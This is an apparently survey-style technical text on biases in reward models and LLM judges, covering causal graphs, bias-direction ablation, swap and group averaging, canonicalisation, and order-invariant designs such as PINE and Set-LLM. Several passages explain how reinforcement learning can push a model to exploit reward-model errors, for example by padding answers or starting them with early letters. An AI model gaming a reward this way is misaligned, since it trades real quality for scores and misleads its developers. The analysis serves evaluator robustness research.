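Researchers often represent the learning of a wrong rule with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw two paths from the text to the reward:

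prompt and response → causal factors → reward

prompt and response → non-causal factors → reward

A robust reward model would score a response on causal factors, which are reasons for a high score, such as the quality of a solution. Non-causal factors, such as length or flattery, would have no direct effect on the reward.

Yang and colleagues write this requirement as statistical independence between the reward and the non-causal factors, which is too strict if taken literally. In the example with 100 pairs, a perfect scorer of quality would still prefer the longer answer in 90 of them, because those answers were better. The appropriate test is to change the length while keeping the quality fixed, and see whether the score changes.

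In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a different causal graph, in which the user's intention and an unrelated artefact together produce the response. They assume that the artefact is independent of the prompt. This assumption fits habitual flattery better than length, since a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a question about the date of an event.

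Lu and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and used its errors to measure how well the response reflects the intention behind the prompt. These errors distinguished original responses from stylistic rewrites with up to 87.7% accuracy, but were close to chance at separating the responses annotators chose from those they rejected. They conclude that the measure adds information the labels lack. The near-chance result could also mean that intention, measured this way, had little to do with the annotators' choices. Safe refusals were another problem, because a refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked.

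Both graphs are assumptions. They help a developer decide what to test, but an arrow from length to reward is not evidence that length affects the reward a particular model gives.

### Where reward models represent their biases

Fein and colleagues tested such arrows inside five reward models. A reward model typically computes its score from the vector h at the last token with a linear formula, r = w·h + c, where w and c are fixed after training. The researchers averaged h over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length one. The result, p, is the direction in which h moves as solutions become wordier. They then removed it:

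h′ = h − (p·h) p

This subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. If verbosity affects the score only through p, the model should now score wordy and concise solutions alike and otherwise work as before.

That is roughly what happened in the Allen Institute's model. It scored verbose correct solutions above wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which confirms that it had been rewarding length. Removing a direction for hedging cut the average penalty on hedged correct answers from 22.6 points to almost nothing. Results for option position varied more across models. On mathematics questions, DeBERTa's spread across positions shrank from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the smallest Skywork model's spread shrank only from 17.2 to 16.0.

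These results come from interventions in which the researchers altered the vector and observed the score. They show that much of the bias on length, hedging and, in some models, position reaches the score along one or a few directions. Because the researchers altered only the final layer, the results can't establish where the bias originates.

As a separate check, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise verbose solutions from h, removed the direction it relied on, and trained a second classifier on what remained. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a random verbose solution above a random concise one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the Allen Institute's model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the linearly readable information about length. In the smallest Skywork model, the score fell from 1.000 to only 0.770,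 so that model encodes length in several directions.

This treatment did not work for agreement with the user. On mathematics questions, removing the agreement direction from the Allen Institute's model raised the rate at which it switched to a user's wrong answer from 75.6% to 88.7%. When the model had got the question wrong alone, the rate at which it adopted a user's correct answer fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and the models seem to represent helpful and harmful agreement in overlapping ways. The link between reward and the writing style of particular language models is still only a correlation.

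### How optimisation enlarges errors

Even errors that average zero over all responses cause trouble once a developer selects for high scores. Write each score as r = q + e, where q is the response's true quality and e is the evaluator's error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves with variances σ_q² and σ_e², the expected error of a response that scores r points above average is

E[e] = r · σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

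With σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 0.5, a fifth of any lead in the score is error. The best of 64 responses will score about 2.6 points above average, and about 0.5 of that will be error. Selection still improves quality, but it also favors responses that the evaluator overrates.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge the error further because it changes which responses the model writes. If the reward model favours length, padding raises the score on every problem, whereas a correct proof needs different steps for each one, so every round of training pushes the model towards padding. The model can also keep lengthening an answer to an easy question after its quality can no longer improve, unless the developer sets a limit. As the answers grow longer than any in the preference data, those data constrain the scores less and less. Yang and colleagues describe this as the language model exploiting the path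 from non-causal factors to the reward.

Direct evidence that language models exploit such errors is limited, and Wu and colleagues rely on earlier research for this claim. In their own experiments, they used two reward models to choose among 64 responses, and in some settings also trained a language model on the chosen ones. One reward model had been trained to score paraphrases alike, and a language-model judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons. However, that model may have chosen better for reasons other than robustness.

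In a more specific test, Fein and colleagues removed only the length direction before using the reward models to choose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias had therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They measured the correlation among answers to the same prompt because the reward model chooses among those answers. On open-ended prompts this correlation averaged 0.10, while pooling the answers to all prompts gave 0.32, which would have overstated the bias about threefold. Choosing once among 64 responses applies much less optimization pressure than thousands of training steps, so length bias could still do much more harm in reinforcement learning.

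## Averaging over versions and standardising the input

Developers often can't retrain an evaluator because they can access it only through a provider's interface. They can still run it on several versions of an input and average the outputs, or convert every version to one standard form and run it once. Either approach can make verdicts exactly independent of the order in which the candidates appear.

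### Splitting a pairwise score

Let v(A, B) be the score a judge gives when A stands first and B second, with positive values favouring the first answer. Define

d = [v(A, B) − v(B, A)] / 2

b = [v(A, B) + v(B, A)] / 2

so that

v(A, B) = b + d

v(B, A) = b − d

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d and leaves b unchanged, so d is the judge's preference for A over B and b is its preference for whichever answer comes first. This split is arithmetic, so it works for any pairwise score.

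Suppose d = 0.4 and b = 0.7. The judge's score is 1.1 when A comes first and 0.3 when B comes first. Both scores are positive, so the judge chooses whichever answer comes first. Half the difference between the scores is 0.4, which equals d and favours A. This is swap averaging, because it averages the judge's support for A in the two orders, 1.1 and −0.3.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same split to judges that choose among five verdicts, from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2). It found that DeepSeek slightly favoured the second position, while a strong preference for the first dominated Nemotron's verdicts. The paper warns that capping scores at ±2 distorts the result. A judge with d = 2 and b = 1 should score 3 and −1, but the 3 is recorded as 2, so half the difference comes out as 1.5 instead of 2.

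The bias b can differ from pair to pair, and swapping removes it for each pair. Some methods use less compute but assume that each judge has a single bias. *DIAL* (2026) estimates one order effect per judge and separates it from the quality scores, much as *BayesJudge* does. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reweights all of a judge's probabilities by one factor, chosen so that both positions win equally often. Like *BayesJudge*, both methods miss position biases that cancel out across topics.

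Swap averaging does not correct errors inside d. Suppose B is really better by 0.2 points, but A is much longer and the judge's length bias adds 0.6 in A's favour. Then d = −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. A is longer in either position, so the judge wrongly picks it in both orders, and averaging gives the same result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured both order effects and padding bias on LLMBar, a test set for judges. The MiniMax models, among the stronger judges, changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. They also had a padding bias of roughly 0.13, which would remain even if swapping removed the order effect.

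### Averaging probabilities

For a judge that returns probabilities, the average support for A is

p̄(A, B) = ½ [ p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A) ]

Exchanging A and B in this formula gives 1 − p̄(A, B), so the average always meets the swap condition.

If the scores b + d and b − d are log-odds, averaging probabilities gives the same winner as averaging scores, because p̄ exceeds one half exactly when d is positive. The strength of the preference can differ, however. In the example, A gets a probability of 0.75 in first place and 0.43 in second. The average is 0.59, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.36, compared with 0.4 from averaging scores.

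*OSCAR* (2026) analyses this loss. Let D = σ(b) − σ(−b) be the judge's net preference for the first position when two answers are equally good. When the answers are close in quality, averaging probabilities multiplies the judge's response to a quality difference by 1 − D². The response falls by 11% when b = 0.7 and by 58% when b = 2. A developer who only needs to pick a winner can average either probabilities or log-odds, but one who trains on the size of the preference should average log-odds.

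*SCOPE* (2026) turns the averaged probability into a measure of uncertainty, its entropy:

s = −[ p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄) ]

If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the average is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50. If it instead gives 0.7 to whichever answer comes first, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum. Developers can send high-entropy pairs to a person, but the entropy doesn't show why a pair is uncertain. The average is 0.5 both for a judge that rates the two answers equally and for one that always favours the first.

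### Calling inconsistent verdicts ties

Many judges return only a label, and developers often declare a tie when the two orders give different winners. The two verdicts agree only if |d| is greater than |b|, so this rule discards every preference weaker than the position bias. With d = 0.4 and b = 0.7, the rule gives a tie, although the scores favour A.

The judge from the earlier worked example was right on 65 of 100 pairs in both orders, wrong on 9 in both, and inconsistent on 26. The tie rule turns the 26 inconsistent pairs into ties. If a tie earns half a mark, the total is 78 out of 100, the same as the judge's mean accuracy over the two orders, so the rule doesn't raise the score. But the remaining verdicts are more reliable, with 65 of 74 (88%) correct. Swap averaging would keep the same 74 verdicts and decide the other 26 by the larger margin. Its accuracy could range from 65% to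 91%, depending on how well the margins reflect quality.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping with the tie rule improved Gemini Flash's results by 4.7 percentage points, while the gains for three other judges were too small to distinguish from chance. But on LLMBar's adversarial questions, where one answer is correct and the other only looks appealing, the rule lowered every judge's results by 3 to 13 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with a rubric produced fewer ties because the judge's two verdicts agreed more often.

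Ties also remove the hardest cases from training data. In tests by Feng and colleagues, even Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the top performers, was inconsistent on about a quarter of the hard pairs. A team that used the rule to label such pairs would get no preference for about a quarter of them.

### Group averaging

Swap averaging is the smallest case of group averaging, which works for any finite group G of transformations. For an evaluator f whose output should be invariant, the average is

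f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · sum over g in G of f(gx)

To prove that it is invariant, transform the input by any member h of the group:

f̄(hx) = (1/|G|) · sum over g in G of f(ghx) = f̄(x)

The last step holds because, as g runs through the group, gh also runs through every member exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. If the output should be equivariant, the developer undoes each transformation on the output before averaging. In swap averaging, undoing the swap changes 0.3 for B into −0.3 for A.

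The proof assumes that f always returns the same output for the same input. If a judge samples its verdicts, only the expected average is invariant.

Averaging leaves an evaluator that is already invariant unchanged. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that it gives the closest function with the required symmetry, measured by squared difference. It also can't increase the squared error. If t is the correct score for every version of x, then

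average of (f(gx) − t)² = (f̄(x) − t)² + variance of f(gx)

Suppose an answer deserves 3 points and a judge gives it 3, 4, 5 and 4 under four orderings of the input. A single score has a mean squared error of 1.5. The average score of 4 has a squared error of 1, because averaging removes the variance of 0.5 but not the judge's one-point overestimate.

### Many candidates

Averaging over every ordering of k candidates takes k! runs, which is 24 for four candidates and over 3.6 million for ten. In *Janossy Pooling*, Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) call this full average intractable for most problems and study alternatives that need less computation.

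If the evaluator names a winner instead of giving scores, the developer can take a majority vote over all k! orders of the candidates. Egressy and Stühmer found that voting made worst-order accuracy equal to average accuracy in their multiple-choice tests, as the proof requires. They break ties at random, so a tied question can still get different answers when the vote is repeated. A fixed rule based on the candidates' text would avoid this. With only two candidates, the vote is tied whenever the evaluator picks a different winner in each order, so the tie rule decides every inconsistent pair.

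Cyclic rotation needs only k runs for k candidates. For four candidates the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which put every candidate in every position once. If a candidate's score is its quality plus a fixed bonus for its position, rotation gives every candidate the same average bonus, so the bias cancels. Rotation doesn't cancel effects between neighbours. B comes straight after A in three of these four orders, but straight after C in three of the four rotations of ACBD. If a candidate looks better after a weak one, the two sets of rotations can produce different winners. Egressy and Stühmer likewise point out that voting over rotations doesn't guarantee the same answer for all orders.

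When orders are sampled at random, the developer chooses the number of runs. The average is right in expectation, and its random error halves each time the number of runs quadruples, but two samples can still give different averages.

Using varied orders can matter more than balancing them exactly. Xu and colleagues compared ways of ordering the score descriptions in a rubric and measured how well the average scores correlated with human ratings. Averaging over ten balanced orders improved the correlation compared with a single run. Ten runs with the same order achieved 8% of that improvement, while three balanced orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. Balanced orders clearly beat repeated runs of the standard order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong position bias. The tests did not reorder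 candidates, and a high average correlation does not guarantee a stable verdict on any one case.

Comparing candidates in pairs keeps an exact guarantee with a moderate number of runs. Each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs needs two runs, so five candidates need 20. The developer then ranks each candidate by its average d against all the others, a method that *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) derives for matrices of comparisons. This produces a ranking even if the judge scores A above B, B above C and C above A. However, Murphy and colleagues prove that averages over pairs can't express every function of three or more items. For example, a judge given two answers at a time can't detect that four of the five reach the same result.

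### Converting inputs to a standard form

Canonicalisation replaces x with a standard form c(x), chosen so that c(gx) = c(x) for every g in the group. The evaluator then needs only one run to compute f(c(x)), which is invariant because all versions of the input have become the same text.

Unicode normalisation is a common example. The letter "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the usual form (NFC) converts both to the single character. It does not convert a Cyrillic "е" to a Latin "e", so it would not prevent the losses of 20 points or more that look-alike characters caused in reward models. Converting look-alikes requires a separate table, which could damage genuine Russian text. A stronger form (NFKC) also standardises full-width letters, but it turns "3²" into "32", which could cause errors when a model judges mathematics.

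For code, a formatter can parse each program and print it with standard spacing, and another tool can rename the variables in order of appearance. Deleting comments would make a program with misleading comments identical to the original. These steps suit a judge of correctness but not a judge of readability. The formatter has to parse the text properly, because one that only deleted spaces would make `rm -rf ~ /build` look like the harmless `rm -rf ~/build`.

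A developer can standardise the order of the candidates by sorting them with a rule that depends only on their content, such as alphabetical order. The judge then gets the same prompt whatever the original order, so its flip rate is zero.

This makes the judge consistent but leaves its position bias in place. With d = 0.4 and b = 0.7, if B sorts first, the score is always 0.3 in B's favour, so B wins every time even though the judge prefers A on content. If the sort key is unrelated to quality, the judge in the 100-pair example would be right on about 78 pairs, so its worst-order accuracy would rise from 65% to about 78% without any improvement in its judgement.

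The choice of sort key also matters. Alphabetical sorting nearly always puts an answer that begins with "Absolutely" before one that begins with "The". If the judge favours the first position, reinforcement learning could teach a model to start its answers with early letters. Sorting by a hash, which turns each text into an apparently random number, spreads the advantage more evenly over many pairs, but it doesn't correct the bias within each pair.

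### Frame averaging

*Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (Puny, Atzmon and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise between running f once and running it |G| times. A frame F(x) is a set of transformations that depends on the input and satisfies F(hx) = hF(x), so transforming the input transforms the set in the same way. The method averages f(g⁻¹x) over the members g of F(x). The members of F(hx) are hg for each g in F(x), and (hg)⁻¹hx = g⁻¹x, so x and hx give the same average. A frame that contains the whole group gives group averaging, and a frame with one member gives canonicalisation.

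For a judge with k candidates, a useful frame is the set of k rotations of the candidate list after sorting it by content. Every starting order produces the same k prompts, so averaging over them gives a result that is exactly invariant to the starting order. Each candidate also appears once in each position.

| Method | Runs for 5 candidates | Runs for 10 candidates | Same result for every starting order? | Equal use of positions? |
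|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 120 | 3,628,800 | Yes | Yes |
| All pairs, both orders | 20 | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation | 5 | 10 | Only for rotated orders | Yes |
| Random orders | Any number | Any number | No | On average |
| Sort, then one run | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Sort, then rotation | 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

### Jumps in the standard form

Sorting the answers by their text removes the judge's sensitivity to the order in which they were supplied, but it can make the judge more sensitive to small edits. If correcting "Teh" to "The" changes which answer sorts first, the judge's support for A switches from d + b to d − b, or the reverse.

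Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that for lists of vectors no choice of standard order avoids such jumps. Sorting single numbers causes no jumps, because two numbers are equal at the moment they change places. But two points in a plane can swap places without meeting, for example by rotating half a turn around their midpoint. A rule without jumps would have to keep the same point first throughout the rotation. Because the final pair of locations is the same as the initial pair, the rule must also put the same location first at the end as at the start. That location now holds the other point, so the order must have jumped during the rotation.

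Dym and colleagues also prove that, for such points, the only frame with equal weights that always preserves continuity is the set of all n! orderings. They therefore propose weighted frames, in which an ordering's weight falls to zero as two items approach a tie. In one experiment, they turned each image of a handwritten digit into 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognise the digits.

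| Treatment of point order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| Average over 25 random orders | 22.6% |
| Sorting from left to right | 85.6% |
| Weighted frame, 5 samples | 85.6% to 85.9% |
| Weighted frame, 25 samples | 88.4% to 88.7% |

With five samples, the two weighted frames tested did barely better than sorting, so the gain from continuity required more samples. The random orders failed because 25 orderings are a negligible share of those possible for 100 points.

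The theorem concerns vectors, and text changes in discrete steps, so it applies to a judge only by analogy. For two answers, swap averaging easily solves the problem, because the two orders make up the whole group and averaging over both adds no jumps.

### When these remedies are enough

For two answers, swap averaging is usually worth doing even though it doubles the number of runs. The developer can do both runs at once, so the verdict need not take longer. Swap averaging does not help a reward model that scores one response at a time. For longer lists, sorted rotations or paired comparisons keep the guarantee with far fewer runs than full averaging.

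Canonicalisation suits precisely defined changes for which a program can compute the standard form, such as changes to accents, code layout and variable names. It also needs the least compute of the options for a safety monitor that has to check every action before it runs.

When several parts of a prompt can change order, the number of possible prompts is the product of the number of orderings of each part. A judge that compares five answers on four criteria, with a five-level rubric, has 120 × 24 × 120 = 345,600 possible prompts. Even two runs per verdict can take too much compute in reinforcement learning, which may need millions of verdicts. Paraphrases can't be listed completely or converted to a standard form by computation, so averaging over a sample of them can reduce the scatter but can't guarantee that wording has no effect. A developer who wants candidate order to have no effect,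 with no advantage for any position and only one run per verdict, has to change the model itself.

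## Models that ignore candidate order by design

Network designers have long built symmetries into models instead of relying on training to teach them. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every place in an image, so shifting the image shifts the filter's output by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges. Group-equivariant networks extend this to other transformations, such as quarter turns and reflections, by applying each filter in every orientation as well. Deep Sets (2017) handles unordered collections. It passes every item through the same network φ, adds up the results and feeds the sum to another network ρ:

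f(x₁, …, xₖ) = ρ( φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₖ) )

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so neither does f, whatever its weights. Egressy and Stühmer call Deep Sets the first permutation-invariant architecture for sets, and see their own language model, Set-LLM, as part of the same line of work. The invariance in Deep Sets is too broad for a judge, which should ignore the order of the answers but not the order of the words within each answer.

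### Scoring each answer on its own

The simplest design never puts two answers in the same prompt. The evaluator gives each answer its own score, as ordinary reward models do, and the preference is the difference:

d(A, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B) = −d(B, A)

When a model scores each answer separately, swapping the answers only reverses the sign of the score difference, so the position preference b from swap averaging is exactly zero. A prompted judge can also score candidates separately, even through a provider's interface. Scoring k candidates takes k runs, each with a shorter prompt than a joint comparison would need.

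*FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test for models that judge formal mathematical proofs, gives a rough idea of how much order dependence these designs avoid. In pairwise comparisons, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised theorem prover, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. The DeepSeek model scored 9.4% on pairs and 13.7% when it graded proofs one at a time. Part of that improvement comes from the scoring rule, which counts a pair only if the model is right in both orders. A score of 13.7% is still very poor, so a judge that order doesn't affect can still be nearly useless.

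Separate scoring also restricts which preferences a model can express. For any three answers,

d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C)

because r(x, B) cancels. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, A has to beat C by two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding probabilities are 73%, 73% and 88%. The rule excludes cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which most developers will welcome. But it also excludes any judgement that depends on the particular pair. Suppose two solutions to a geometry problem agree for nine lines and differ on the tenth. A judge that has both in its prompt can find the disagreement and check that line. A model that scores them separately has to check all ten lines of each solution, and if it overlooks the error, the two scores will be nearly equal.

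A further limitation is that scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if the scores of all responses to a prompt x rise by the same amount, c(x), and *Poolwise* (2026) points out that this amount can differ between prompts. Training on pairs therefore leaves c(x) undetermined, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 1 on another. This does no harm when a developer picks the best of 64 responses to a single prompt, but a safety monitor that compares every score with one threshold needs a common zero point. Training on numerical ratings instead of comparisons supplies one, because the loss then penalises shifts away from the rated values.

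Scoring each answer separately does not remove every order effect from a prompted judge. Xu and colleagues tested judges that graded one answer at a time, and these judges still favoured certain positions in the rubric.

When the candidates share a long context, running the model once for each of them repeats a lot of work. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), which ranks items for a recommendation system, puts all the candidates into one prompt but lets each attend only to the shared context and itself. If every candidate also starts from the same position number, the score of candidate i depends only on the context H and the candidate's own text cᵢ:

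sᵢ = g(H, cᵢ)

This method also scores each candidate separately, but it does so in one pass. A judge using it could grade ten replies to a long conversation while processing the conversation only once, though the judge still could not compare the replies with one another.

### Shared positions and blocked attention

A small change to this design allows some comparison between candidates. The candidates still can't attend to each other, but the tokens after them, including the one that yields the verdict, can attend to all of them. Parallel Context Windows (2023) and Set-Based Prompting both work this way, and both can be used on an existing model without further training. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes Set-Based Prompting and proves that it is independent of order.

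Suppose the question takes up positions 0 to 9, answer A has 50 tokens and answer B has 40. Both answers start at position 10, so A ends at 59 and B at 49, and the closing instruction can start at 60 whichever answer comes first. Swapping the answers doesn't change any token's position number. It also doesn't change which tokens can attend to which, because that depends only on whether two tokens belong to the same answer. The verdict token therefore computes a weighted average over the same vectors with the same weights.

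McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that shared positions would be enough for the guarantee even if the candidates could attend to each other, as long as the attention rule used the shared position numbers. They still block attention between candidates because, with three candidates, the first token of each would otherwise attend to three tokens with the same position number, which never happens in training. The verdict token still attends to tokens with duplicate position numbers. They acknowledge that blocking gives the model less information and reduces the computation it does.

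In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) show why a designer has to treat positions and attention together. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 75 four-option questions, with the options in all 24 orders. They gave each option a place in a fixed order based only on its content, instead of having the options share positions, and used this order for the position encoding, the attention mask or both.

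| What followed the content-based order | Same answer in all 24 orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.3% | 38.9% |
| Position encoding only | 20.0% | 28.7% |
| Attention mask only | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Both | 96.0% | 32.4% |

Either change alone made the model less consistent, probably because the positions and the mask then implied different orders, which never happened in training. Both changes together nearly removed the sensitivity to candidate order but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

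The accuracy lost by a model not trained for blocked attention seems to depend on the task. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that on multiple-choice questions, the effect was usually within the range caused by reordering the options. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, improved accuracy by including the new format in training. The loss was larger when Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied Parallel Context Windows to judges on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where guessing gives 50%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.5%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary inference with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 53.4%, compared with 59.3%. One would expect this loss if judges check long solutions partly by comparing them, though the unfamiliar input may also explain some of it.

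### PINE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose PINE, a method that lets the candidate answers attend to each other. It makes two changes to attention in every layer of an existing model and requires no training.

The method first lets candidates attend to each other in both directions. Attention within each candidate stays causal, which preserves the word order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) gives some independent support for dropping the causal mask. A model can ignore an order by learning to undo it, but this always requires moving at least one item to an earlier position, and the causal mask prevents information from travelling in that direction. In the paper's experiments, removing the mask raised accuracy at undoing a reordering from chance to nearly perfect. A model can also be invariant without undoing the order, as with blocked attention,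 which doesn't let later candidates influence earlier ones.

PINE then replaces the positions from the prompt with positions based on content. The query, in the vocabulary of attention, is the token whose vector the layer is updating, and the keys are the tokens it draws on. For each pair of tokens i and j, PINE computes the attention weight without any position encoding:

importance(i, j) = softmax( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

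where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key vectors and d is their length. To get the importance of candidate D₂ to candidate D₁, it adds up these weights over all tokens i in D₁ and j in D₂, and divides by the number of tokens in D₂. It then orders the candidates so that the more important ones are closer to the query. The query's own candidate always comes last, because a language model has learned to attend from later positions to earlier ones. The result differs from any ordinary prompt in that a candidate can have one position when one token attends to it and another position when a different token does.

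With two answers, the procedure puts the answer whose tokens are the queries second and the other answer first. Importance therefore affects the order only for tokens after both answers, such as the verdict token.

Dividing by length proved essential. In pilot experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues added up the weights without dividing and found that this replaced the position bias with a length bias, though they give no figures. Summing favours longer responses because they have more tokens. Suppose the verdict token gives an average weight of 0.003 to each of A's 100 tokens and 0.002 to each of B's 300. The totals are 0.3 and 0.6, so B would take the closer position even though A has the higher average. Taking the maximum weight instead of the average gave noticeably worse results.

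PINE's sorting is a kind of canonicalisation inside the network, so it has the same weakness as sorting the answers in the prompt. A small edit that reverses the order of importance abruptly changes the candidates' positions. Any single change should matter less in PINE because many layers and heads sort separately. However, the guarantee covers only the order of the candidates, not small changes in their wording.

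### Why PINE is invariant

Induction over the layers proves that each token has the same vector whatever the order of the candidates.

Before the first layer, a token's vector comes from a lookup table with one vector per vocabulary entry, so it does not depend on the token's position. The model adds position information only later, inside attention.

Now assume that the claim holds for the vectors that enter some layer. The layer computes queries, keys and values from each token separately, so these don't depend on the order of the candidates. PINE calculates importance scores from queries and keys alone, before any position encoding, and derives positions from those scores, so the scores and positions don't depend on the input order either. Every candidate can attend to every other, whatever their order. The attention output is therefore the same for any input order. The remaining operations,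 normalisation and the feed-forward network, process each token separately, so their output doesn't depend on the order either. The claim therefore holds for the vectors that leave the layer and, by induction, for those that leave the last layer.

The argument fails if PINE skips any layer, attention head or token, or makes only one of its two changes. In a test on answering questions from retrieved documents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the two-way attention but kept the original positions. The full method was only 0.3 points more accurate on average, and 1.5 points more accurate with 20 documents, so the new positions are mainly needed for the guarantee.

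### How PINE performs as a judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench. They first measured how often ordinary judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The average over four groups of questions was 10.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 39.2% for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, the least stable judge. The paper's text gives 48.0% as the highest rate, which is the Qwen model's rate on chat questions, but the detailed results show 57.4% for that model on safety questions.

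The main result is a gain of 8 to 10 points on reasoning questions, compared with ordinary inference on answers in random order. The table shows the accuracy of all nine judges on those questions. The column of averages is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
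| Llama-3, 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8B | 43.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen1.5, 7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5, 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5, 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5, 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

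PINE's gains over random order range from 0.8 to 11.7 points and average 7.1. But accuracy with random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for four of the judges it is lower than in either one. The gap is as large as 6.8 points for the 32B Qwen model, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Measured against the average of the two fixed orders, PINE's mean gain on reasoning falls to about 3.6 points. Against this average, Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing, and the 72B Qwen1.5 model loses nearly seven points. On the whole benchmark, the mean gain falls from 1.7 points to 0.8. PINE therefore seems to provide its guarantee without reducing average accuracy, and perhaps with a modest gain on reasoning, but an estimate of 8 to 10 points is too optimistic.

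PINE reduced accuracy on some types of question. The 4B Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 18.4% on a set of requests that models should refuse, although it rose from 47.0% to 71.0% on another set, of refusals to offensive requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inspected the errors and found that judges using PINE were somewhat more likely to answer the user's question instead of comparing the two replies, or to give the verdict in the wrong format. The judges also put too much weight on helpfulness in safety prompts. A team that uses PINE in safety work should therefore check accuracy on safety questions separately.

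PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference on judging, and about eight times as long on question answering with 20 documents. The researchers had not optimised their code, so a better implementation could be faster. For two answers, swap averaging also takes about twice as long as ordinary inference, but it works with any judge and needs no access to the model's internals. For the two judges compared, PINE was 4.4 and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning than a method that combined the results of different orders, but less than one point more accurate over the whole benchmark. PINE compares better when there are many candidates, since rotating 20 documents through every position would take 20 runs.

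### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer return to blocked attention and shared positions, but train the model to work with them. They present Set-LLM as the first permutation-invariant language model of the decoder-only type, the type to which nearly all current chat models belong. Set-Based Prompting had already given such models the same guarantee a year earlier, so what Set-LLM mainly adds is the training and a different attention mask. The conversion has four steps:

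1. Remove the position encoding, by setting every position to zero.
2. Replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt attend to each other.
3. Add new position numbers that restart from the same value for each candidate.
4. Block attention between different candidates.

After the first two steps, the model ignores candidate order because it ignores all order, including that of the words within each candidate. The third step restores the order of those words.

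The fourth step is necessary because position numbers alone don't record which words belong together. Egressy and Stühmer illustrate this with two people's opinions. One thinks that Paris is great and London is awful, and the other thinks the reverse. Written as unordered pairs of facts, the two inputs are

{ "Paris is great", "London is awful" }

{ "Paris is awful", "London is great" }

Suppose one person writes "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another writes "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If the two sentences in each input share position numbers, "Paris" and "London" get the first number, "is" gets the second, and "great" and "awful" get the third. The model then receives the same six tokens with the same six numbers for both people, and if every token can attend to every other, it produces the same output. A judge built this way could not determine which of two answers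 made which claim. A mask that stops tokens from attending to the other sentence makes the two inputs distinguishable, because the vector for "great" then depends on whether its sentence contains "Paris" or "London".

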